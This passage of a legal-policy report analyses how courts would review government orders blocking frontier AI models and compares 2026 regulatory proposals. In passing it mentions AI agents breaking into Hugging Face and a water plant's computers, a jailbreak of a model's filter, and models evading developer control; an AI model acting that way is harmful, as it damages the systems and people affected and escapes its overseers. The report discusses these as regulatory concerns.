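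Judges are especially reluctant to overrule an agency's scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. Nobody could check this because no permanent store existed. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption and said that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". The NRC helped its case by discussing the uncertainty openly and making cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same calculation.

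An AI regulator could do the same with METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could choose one, explain why that way of scoring cheating fits the danger it fears, and say what the other two would have shown. A court would probably accept a well-explained choice even if other experts preferred another.

Deference is harder to justify if the agency lacks the expertise it claims. BIS leaves the assessment of models to CAISI, so a judge would have more reason to defer to a BIS decision based on CAISI's findings than to one based on BIS officials' own impressions of a model.

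In the supply-chain case, the government argued that predicting such risks was within its special expertise. Judge Lin answered that even with "maximum deference," a court could not uphold a prediction of sabotage that had no articulable basis. She also inferred that officials had written their reasons to fit a decision already made. They prepared the factual basis one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation, and they changed their account of the danger during the lawsuit.

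A court can set aside a decision if the official reason isn't the real one. Under ordinary review, that could have been a problem for the Fable 5 order, since the reasons in Lutnick's letter differed from those officials gave journalists.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

For 40 years, American courts also deferred to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find an agency's view persuasive.

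This helps a developer whose case depends on the meaning of a word. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether letting a foreigner use Fable 5 "releases" technology to them under export rules. In 2016, BIS explained that potential access to technology was not a release. BIS might now argue that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers (distillation). But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the human-readable source code from it.

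The word "release" comes from BIS's own regulations, and courts may still defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous. *Loper Bright* concerns how courts interpret statutes, so it wouldn't necessarily settle the argument in Anthropic's favour.

*Loper Bright* did not reduce judges' deference to agencies on facts and predictions. In a 2025 case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court repeated that courts should defer substantially when an agency exercises discretion that Congress has given it. If Congress let an agency block models that pose an "unreasonable risk", judges would decide the outer limits of that phrase and leave the agency much of the judgement within them.

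The agency would have a weaker case if it relied on an older law that never mentioned AI. The Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of great economic or political importance. Partly for this reason, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law to create an approval regime.

Even a developer that wins in court may not be able to release its model. The court normally sends the decision back to the agency, which can reach the same result with better reasons. Judges sometimes leave a restriction in place while the agency reconsiders if lifting it would cause serious disruption.

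### How European courts review the evidence

In the EU, a company's challenge goes first to the General Court, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law. On complex scientific questions, the courts look for a "manifest error" and don't substitute their own assessment for the Commission's. But since *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, they have also checked that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and that it can support the conclusion.

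Court review can be quite demanding, as a case about titanium dioxide showed. In 2019, the Commission classified some powders of this white pigment as suspected carcinogens when inhaled. It relied on a study in which rats developed lung tumours. The study was informative only if the rats' lungs had not been severely overloaded with dust. The EU's scientific committee had calculated the overload from the density of single particles, but the particles clump together, and the clumps take up more space in the lungs. The General Court annulled the classification in 2022, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in August 2025.

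The misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy test is a similar flaw. If the Commission withdrew GPT-6 Astra because the model had solved that test, and didn't consider how much the router had helped, a court might well find a manifest error. The small number of runs would be less of a problem, provided the Commission acknowledged it.

The courts also check proportionality, but they usually give officials some room on complex technical choices and ask whether a measure was "manifestly inappropriate". So the Commission would not have to prove that every possible filter would fail, but ignoring one the developer had offered would be risky.

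The titanium dioxide litigation took more than five years, which is far too long for the developer of a frontier model to wait. It can ask the court to suspend a measure while the case is pending, but it must show urgency, and judges rarely treat lost revenue as irreparable harm.

### What the company is entitled to see

In 2012, Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used. Citing national security, President Obama ordered it to sell them. The company had spoken to the federal committee that reviews foreign investment, but nobody had told it what the evidence was.

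The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that this violated Ralls's constitutional right to due process. The government owed the company notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2014). Letting Ralls submit its own evidence was "plainly not enough", as Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) quotes the court, because the company could not tailor that evidence to concerns it didn't know about. But Jones Day's *DC Circuit Holds That CFIUS Must Provide Due Process* (2014) notes that the government did not have to disclose classified evidence.

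The foreign investment law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that it could still review whether the process was constitutional, according to Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided*. A developer could make the same argument against an export control order, even though such orders are exempt from ordinary review. The developer might at least obtain the unclassified evidence, even if the court never considered whether the model was dangerous.

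A developer whose model is already in use would probably have a stronger claim than one whose model is unreleased. Ralls had a property interest because it had already completed its purchase, whereas most buyers notify the committee first, as JD Supra's *DC Circuit Court's Surprising Ruling* points out. Anthropic already had customers when the government cut off Fable 5. A developer awaiting its first approval may have only a hope of future sales. Mark and Scher recommend that any approval law state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

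In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit applied similar requirements to a damaging label, the Pentagon's listing of Hesai, a Chinese technology company, as a "Chinese military company". The listing made Hesai ineligible for some government contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarises the ruling as requiring the government to give notice, disclose the unclassified material and allow a written reply before it imposes such a label, unless it shows a particular need for urgency.

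Anthropic's case shows why it matters when the government discloses its reasons. The Pentagon assumed in its memo that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic had no such access and could have corrected the mistake in a letter if it had seen the memo. The government later filed all its evidence on the court's public docket, so it could hardly claim that secrecy had prevented it from showing Anthropic the memo earlier.

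### Predictions and secret evidence in the TikTok case

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the government's national security prediction without proof that the feared harm had ever happened. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand Americans' data from ByteDance because it had better ways to get it. The Court asked only whether the government had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. It found enough evidence in the amount of data the app collected, Chinese laws that require companies to help with intelligence work, and China's long record of gathering data on Americans.

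An AI regulator could draw a similar inference from a model's measured abilities, a weakness in its safeguards and the existence of a group known to carry out the relevant kind of attack. It might not have to show that the group had used the model. But the justices were deferring to Congress, which had passed the law by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. A court would probably defer less to an agency that had studied a model for only a weekend.

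The government had also submitted classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but the justices decided the case on the public record alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, because a party normally has a right to see the evidence against it and show that it is untrue. The Court did not rule that secret evidence is always unacceptable.

American judges sometimes read classified evidence without showing it to the other side, as in some cases about terrorist organisations. A judge can check whether the documents support the government's claim, but may not notice a technical mistake that the developer's engineers would see at once. Britain partly addresses this with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who challenge secret evidence on a party's behalf but usually cannot discuss it with that party.

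EU judges expect to see the evidence themselves. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), Kadi, a Saudi businessman, challenged sanctions that the EU had imposed because the United Nations suspected him of supporting al-Qaeda. The Court of Justice held that judges must verify that at least one of the reasons given has a factual basis and is sufficient to support the sanctions. Judges may keep evidence from the person for security reasons, perhaps giving him a summary, but they must disregard any evidence that officials won't show the court. Kadi won because officials had produced no evidence for the allegations he denied. The Commission could therefore lose a case if it withdrew a model because of intelligence that a member state refused to share with the judges.

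### Can the threshold itself be secret?

A secret threshold is a bigger problem than secret evidence, because a developer that doesn't know the rule can't tell whether it has broken the rule. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) says it is unclear which models the unpublished framework for the voluntary US review covers and who may read the framework. While the review remains voluntary, the government can't formally punish a developer for crossing a threshold the developer hasn't seen.

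If Congress made the review binding, the secrecy would be much harder to defend. American courts generally don't let an agency penalise a company under a rule the company had no fair chance to know. Officials could show the thresholds to a developer's security-cleared staff, which might satisfy this requirement for the largest companies. But a small developer might have no cleared staff, and outsiders still couldn't tell whether officials treated every company alike.

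The good reasons for secrecy are mainly reasons to hide the test questions rather than the threshold. The details of a hacking threshold might reveal which weaknesses the government knows about, and developers might tune their models to score just below a published limit. Universities publish the pass mark but keep the questions secret until the exam. The regulator in the water-plant case could likewise announce that it will delay any model that breaks into more than three of 20 control programs, without identifying the programs.

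Secrecy also makes it hard to apply the lessons of one case to the next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published three days after the Fable 5 order, called the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* argues that when officials decide privately on contested facts, it is hard to tell which theory of control they are applying. The next developer should check its customers more carefully if the government feared access by China, but should work on its filter if the government feared the jailbreak.

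### Stopping publication in advance

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Judges are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are government measures that block speech before it is published. If releasing a model counts as speech, the government might have to prove much more than ordinary safety law requires.

In June 1971, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* published parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government asked the courts to stop them, and the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely" cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Lawyers often treat those words as the standard for a prior restraint.

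The government did better in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together without access to classified documents. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. He accepted that readers could not build a bomb at home, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

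The magazine case is a useful comparison for dangerous weights, which a court can't recall once someone has posted them. But everyone agreed on what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The incidents of 2026 give the government more to cite, although none comes close to a nuclear explosion.

The closest case involved an encryption program called Snuffle, which Daniel Bernstein wrote in the 1990s as a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. The State Department refused to let him share either the source code or the paper describing it, according to the legal publication Lawfare. A district court held that source code is speech. In 1999, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled 2-1 that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. But the court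 withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

### Is a model speech?

The answer may differ for a model's code, its weights and its outputs. The code used to train a model has the best claim to protection, because engineers read it, discuss it and teach with it. But Mark and Scher note that courts since *Bernstein* have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does, including restrictions on files for making untraceable guns.

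Mark and Scher think weights are probably not speech, because nobody communicates ideas by reading out trillions of numbers, and the numbers instruct a machine, much as object code does. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may express something although its lift shafts don't. They also give the best counterargument, that a language model's function is to produce expression, so a court may be unable to separate function from expression. The digital rights group EFF argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as the old encryption controls. Researchers, including Trevino and Nikolich (2026) in *Securing the Weights*, are still debating whether weights are protected, and the Supreme Court has not decided.

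The case for protecting outputs is stronger. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) bases it on two established rights. Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source, and companies have a right to make editorial choices, which Barthold thinks include choosing training data and designing safeguards. The Supreme Court protected the right to receive information in 1965, when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda.

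Others doubt that a chatbot's answers are speech at all. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* questions who is speaking when a chatbot talks to a child. The first court to face the issue was hearing a lawsuit by a mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. It said in 2025 that it was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage. The case settled without a final answer, according to Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), which argues that many outputs deserve protection.

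Courts will probably protect at least some outputs, because people use chatbots to write and to learn. That would not protect everything a model does. An AI agent that breaks into a water plant's computers does it by sending text, but so does a human hacker, whom the First Amendment does not protect. An explanation of how to grow a virus is closer to ordinary speech, so a regulator might find it easier to block a model for hacking than for giving biological advice.

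### What the government would have to prove

If a court accepted the free-speech argument, the government's task would depend on how the court classified the restriction:

| How the court sees the block | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| It doesn't restrict speech | The decision is lawful and not arbitrary |
| It restricts speech, but not because of what the model says | An important interest, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary |
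| It restricts speech because of what the model says | A compelling interest, and a narrowly tailored restriction |
| It is a classic prior restraint, like the one in the Pentagon Papers case | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage that will surely follow |

In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and used the standard in the second row. It held that collecting data has nothing to do with the content of videos. TikTok had proposed several milder measures, but the Court did not require the government to choose the least restrictive one. The notice in the water-plant case would probably pass this test, because it concerned hacking, lasted two months and left existing partners with access.

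A refusal based on biological advice might fall into the third row. The government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let it ban people from training terrorist groups, even in how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to show that either group in the case was planning an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think the spread of biological weapons would fit this precedent, but that some courts might find loss of control too abstract.

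The government would also have to show that its restriction was narrow. Blocking a model's release withholds cooking advice and history lessons along with the dangerous answers. If a filter could remove only the dangerous answers, a court might strike down the restriction. The duty to consider mitigations would then come from the Constitution, so Congress could not remove it.

Almost no current evidence about AI would meet the "surely" standard in the last row. The trial with 40 volunteers fell far short of it, showing only that the model probably exceeded the legal limit.

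An approval regime could also conflict with *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide promptly, go to court quickly and carry the burden of proof. If those requirements applied to AI models, Congress could not make developers prove safety before release. Mark and Scher expect approval rules to survive, partly because the *Freedman* requirements are unnecessary if the rules don't depend on the content of speech. They acknowledge the objection that training a model to pass a safety test may also change what it says about unrelated subjects.

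A developer might not need the Constitution at all, because ordinary law already includes some of the same protections. According to Harvard Law Review, export rules exempt software that has been widely disseminated, and a separate sanctions law exempts "informational materials". Legion raised the sanctions exemption in its abandoned lawsuit over Fable 5. The export exemption may matter more for downloadable weights, because once a developer has published them for anyone to copy, the Commerce Department may no longer be able to use export controls to restrict them.

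## What would current proposals require a regulator to show?

Congress has not yet passed a federal law on frontier AI, so American officials who want to stop a model's release must persuade its developer or stretch an older legal power to cover it. That could change after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Their leaders have joined calls for a law, although the White House may not welcome one (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Bills from the current Congress lapse when it ends, but legislators will probably reuse their wording. The proposals differ most on who decides whether a model is dangerous, and some would give the regulator no say at all.

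### Anthropic's framework: four violations

The framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an outside evaluator would publish a review of it. A government agency could then act on any of four violations:

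1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards in place.

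The fourth violation requires a named type of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, or automated research that could make the other three worse. It also takes mitigations into account. But the developer or the evaluator makes the finding, so the agency mostly has to cite it.

One of the safeguards against overreach that Anthropic suggests, "cabined discretion", would make this a strict limit. Under it, the agency "may not pursue remedies based on its own assessment of risk". The regulator in the water-plant case had tested the model, its filter and its identity checks, but it could not have acted on those results. It could have acted only if an evaluator had reached the same conclusion or had done a poor job.

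If the agency thought an evaluator had missed a danger, it might get around this limit by arguing that the evaluator must have had too little time or access. Anthropic would also like a government body to be able to do the evaluations eventually. The agency could then rely on another official's finding, and the limit would constrain it much less.

The words "as deployed" may be a bigger problem. Read literally, they cover only models that people already use, so the agency would struggle to block a dangerous model's first release under the fourth violation. It could ban the developer's next models until the developer fixed the problem. The framework also doesn't require an outside evaluation before each release. The developer has to publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, when it deploys a more capable model. But the evaluator reviews the six-monthly risk reports, and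 at the time of release the latest one might be several months old or the next one several months away.

Another suggested safeguard would require the agency to sue for a fine or a ban instead of imposing one itself. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency might be able to impose a provisional measure, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic also suggests expedited court review for developers and a duty to hold equally capable models to the same standards.

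Anthropic presents these safeguards as options, so the framework does not settle who carries the burden of proof. An agency that had to sue would normally carry it. If the agency could impose a ban directly, the developer would have to go to court and show what was wrong with the ban.

### The draft bill: a detailed case to a judge

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. An evaluator that found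 an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

The draft would require much more explanation than the framework would. Commerce would have to make a detailed case for why the model poses a risk, separate from anything an evaluator had written, as Hashim reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, which would be a substantial change because American judges normally defer to agencies on technical predictions. The judge would also have to consider the harm that a block "would cause to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public".

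A duty to consider that harm is not quite the same as a duty to consider mitigations. A judge might well ask whether a better filter would do less damage than a ban, and Commerce would be wise to have an answer. But Hashim does not mention any requirement for Commerce to explain, when it files its case, why the available mitigations would fail.

The word "imminent" could matter even more. A judge could read it as the D.C. Circuit did in the 1972 pesticide case, which allowed for harm a year or two away, or could require a danger expected within days. A developer might also argue that an unreleased model poses no imminent risk to the public. Neely (2026) predicts in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that the bill will be "won or lost" on such details, including the burden of proof and who may bring the case.

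The draft would bar any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model. Anthropic had reason to want such a clause after the Fable 5 order. But the clause might not prevent a similar order, because the export control office that cut off Fable 5 is part of Commerce.

Hashim argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. He points to the demanding court procedure and to a clause that would keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

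Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company would like to see in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement. Cimino conceded that the wording on preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, was "not precise enough". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has said it will revise the draft.

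### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked Congress for considerably more. Mynavi News sets out the five principles in his November 30 essay:

- Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as for its general release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or authorised third parties would test and audit models. Authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to society.
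- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with nearly the same access as employees.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
- Authorities could block training or deployment if a model reached a certain level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

The second principle calls for a clear procedure, but "unacceptable" could mean almost anything until a legislature defines it. The fifth would give the regulator the more manageable task of showing that a model had reached a defined capability and that its safeguards fell short of a defined standard. The regulator would not have to describe who might attack what.

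Hashim notes that Anthropic's October draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. To apply the fifth principle, Congress would have to write those standards into the statute and amend them as models improve, or give an agency the rulemaking power that the draft denies Commerce.

The waiting period is unusual because the government would not have to show that a particular model was dangerous. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would slow the process and give people time to study each new model. The developer could still sell the model during the wait.

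An agency could extend the waiting period, but it should have to give reasons, because an extension is a decision about one company's model, while the original wait applies to everyone. It could reasonably be required to state what it still needs to learn and how long that will take.

### OpenAI's plan: tests without a power to block

OpenAI also published a plan in June, under which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the requirement therefore "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI had too few testers to meet its deadlines, developers could release models before it finished evaluating them.

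The government would have nothing to prove under this plan, because it could not refuse a release. But if a developer ignored CAISI's warning about a bad test result and a disaster followed, the victims' lawyers would make the warning central to their case. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, considers liability for severe harm the part of the plan that would give the other obligations force, but also the hardest part to define. Liability works less well when a company could not afford to pay for the harm, because it would face the same bankruptcy whether a disaster cost ten times what it is worth or a thousand times.

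OpenAI went on to call for mandatory national rules in September.

An Atlantic Council author proposed nearly the opposite. The government could stop a model, but only with a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". It would have to notify Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days. The time limits would have changed little in the Fable 5 case, which was over in 18 days, but the required finding would have changed a lot, because officials described a danger and not a broad harm already under way. Requiring "ongoing" harm is reasonable for withdrawing a model that is already causing damage, but it would make the power almost useless before a release.

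### The FRONTIER Act: do the benefits outweigh the risk?

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a broad discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined rules for frontier developers with a three-year restriction on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but argued that it overrode so many state laws that it would do more harm than good as written. His *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) argues for fixing it. In July, the frontier rules became a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

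Under the act, a developer's safeguards count as acceptable mitigation if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This test is close to the formula from the bicycle case. A model with expected benefits of $4 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $3 billion would pass.

A model whose benefits exceed its remaining risk would pass under the definition, even if the developer could remove most of that risk with a cheap filter. A court applying negligence law would take the filter into account.

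Private evaluators, licensed by an under secretary of commerce, would apply the test to the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. To get a licence, an evaluator would need a procedure for prescribing corrective action when a developer falls short. If a model it had verified later proved inadequately safeguarded, the evaluator would lose its licence unless it could show that it had identified the problem and "recommended corrective actions adequate to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and that the failure occurred because the developer had not carried them out.

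An evaluator would therefore have a strong reason to tell the developer exactly what to fix. The FDA has a similar duty when it refuses a drug, but here the duty would fall on a private firm that could lose its business. The evaluator might become too cautious as a result, but that is probably less of a worry than an evaluator that wants to please its client.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk is similar to California's, but also includes help with a "cyber weapon". It could therefore cover a hacker who used a model to build one but directed the work himself, which California's definition seems to leave out.

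According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government could also halt the deployment of dangerous models. The act defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Here "present or impending" describes the risk, not the harm. A dangerous model arguably creates a present risk as soon as it exists, so the word "imminent" might do very little to restrain an official who wanted to act.

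### Other bills in Congress

Earlier bills focused on who would inspect the models. In 2024, a group of senators led by Mitt Romney introduced a bill to establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The same year, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model act under which developers of the most powerful systems would have needed a licence, much as drug companies need approval.

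A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers disclose information about advanced systems before deploying them, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which supports the bill. Its stated purpose, in the U.S. Senate text, is to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs to oversee AI. A developer that refused to hand over the information could not deploy, and the government would not have to allege any danger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise did not have to allege danger when it refused Oklo's application.

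Members of both parties introduced a bill in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. If "capable" refers to the model alone, the department would not have to show much, because safeguards don't change what the model could do without them. A developer's filters and user checks might then not count.

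Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, which Casar describes as AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Developers who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Nobody would have to identify a threat pathway, because Congress would already have decided that the whole class was too dangerous. But a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system belonged to that class. METR produced three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that experts might find it hard to agree on whether a system qualifies.

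### The main proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who must make the case | Harm to name | What else counts | Timing | Who decides or checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | The agency, if it has to sue | One of four risk types, or a faulty evaluation | Safeguards in place | Court cases could be fast-tracked | The agency or a court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department | Imminent risk from one of three sources, above 50 people or $1 billion | The harm a block would do | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | A federal judge, without deference |
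| Amodei's principles | The authority, except during the first waiting period | Unacceptable risk, or a missed safety standard | Whether safeguards match capability | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next one | An agency |
| OpenAI's plan | Nobody, because CAISI can't block | None | Possible liability after a disaster | Release if CAISI misses its deadline | The developer |
| Atlantic Council author | The government | "Broad, ongoing harm" | Notice to Congress within 48 hours | Expires after 30 days | The government |
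| FRONTIER Act (evaluations) | A licensed evaluator | Risk from one incident, above 50 people or $1 billion | Benefits, and safeguards that reduce the risk | Annual audits of compliance with safety frameworks | The Commerce Department oversees evaluators |

Anthropic's framework, which limits officials' discretion, bars evaluators with a financial interest in the developer. Officials could not have relied on Amazon's report about Fable 5, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and would have had to ask someone else to repeat the work. Under the draft bill, they would have had to persuade a judge that the jailbreak created an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, which would have been difficult with the evidence they disclosed. Under Amodei's fifth principle, they would have asked the more useful question of whether the safeguards were strong enough for a model so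 good at hacking.

The water-plant notice would face a different obstacle under Anthropic's draft. The harm it named, a town without water for days, might fall short of the draft's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, unless the town was large or the outage killed hospital patients. The regulator could lose despite its careful reasons. It would have a stronger case if it had evidence that a gang could attack many plants in a single operation.

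TechSpot mocked the threshold for implying that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would be acceptable. Neely replies that a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms acceptable. Other laws can deal with those, for example through fines or damages. But if a smaller harm is likely and a two-month delay would prevent it, it seems odd to deny the regulator the power to order that delay.

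### Are the powers too weak?

Hashim quotes Bullock's warning that because evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft does forbid payments tied to the outcome, but an evaluator may still be lenient in order to be hired again. Bullock's criticism applies much less to the other two proposals. The June framework suggests licensing evaluators, rating them on the rigour of their reasoning and assigning the best ones to developers at random. The FRONTIER Act would require licences and revoke them for bad work.

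Reports can also be technically complete but misleading. In his review of the five principles, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, doubts that any specification for risk reports could prevent a reluctant developer from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own separate one.

The June framework would ban misleading statements and require the evaluator to comment publicly on a report's rigour and redactions. Evaluators could generally publish their concerns without the developer's permission, which METR could not do when it worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. These rules would catch lies and serious omissions. They would not help an agency with limited discretion if a complete report was wrong and an honest, properly informed evaluator was wrong too.

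Mowshowitz supports placing evaluators inside companies but has similar doubts about it. He thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that Anthropic's draft would direct the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. The judge would almost certainly consider the harm of leaving it available anyway, since Commerce would have to prove that harm to win. But the instruction might influence a close case. The developer could give exact figures for its lost revenue, while Commerce could offer only an uncertain estimate of a disaster. A judge directed to consider the harm of blocking the model might then give too little weight to the harm of leaving it available. Legislators could fix this by adding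 the missing harm to the same sentence.

Some critics think that slowing development is not enough, even if a regulator's powers work well. Casar answered Amodei's essay by repeating his call for a ban. Amodei says that stopping development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he thinks companies can build AI safely. They disagree about how dangerous AI is as a whole, and better rules for individual models would not resolve that.

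### Could officials or companies misuse them?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. This worry is fair, because in 2026 a federal judge found that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to punish it for criticising the government.

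Anthropic's June framework is meant to constrain officials. Its list of violations does not include criticising the president. Officials could not penalise or favour a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' evaluations or dangerous capabilities, and the developer could get a fast hearing in court. With court enforcement, an official who simply disliked a company would need evidence that satisfied a judge.

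People who worry more about AI than about the government see the same features as weaknesses. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, writes that Anthropic "is more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than that the government will fail to enforce rules against everyone. In the same article, Bullock offers the more sympathetic explanation that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, the powers that a president with a grudge could most easily abuse.

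Court enforcement seems to offer better protection than cabined discretion. A judge can stop an official who invents a danger and still consider good evidence from any source. Cabined discretion would exclude honest government tests along with dishonest ones, even though the government's own testers may sometimes be the first to notice a problem, especially if the evidence is classified.

An official could also favour a company by doing nothing, and the proposals deal with this less well. Anthropic's framework would let a developer challenge a measure against it, but does not provide for anyone to challenge an agency that ignored a finding of significant risk. State governments might want to step in, but the October draft would stop them from suspending the model. In June, Anthropic had argued that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. If Congress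 does take that power from the states, it could at least make the agency publish its reasons whenever it decides not to act on such a finding.

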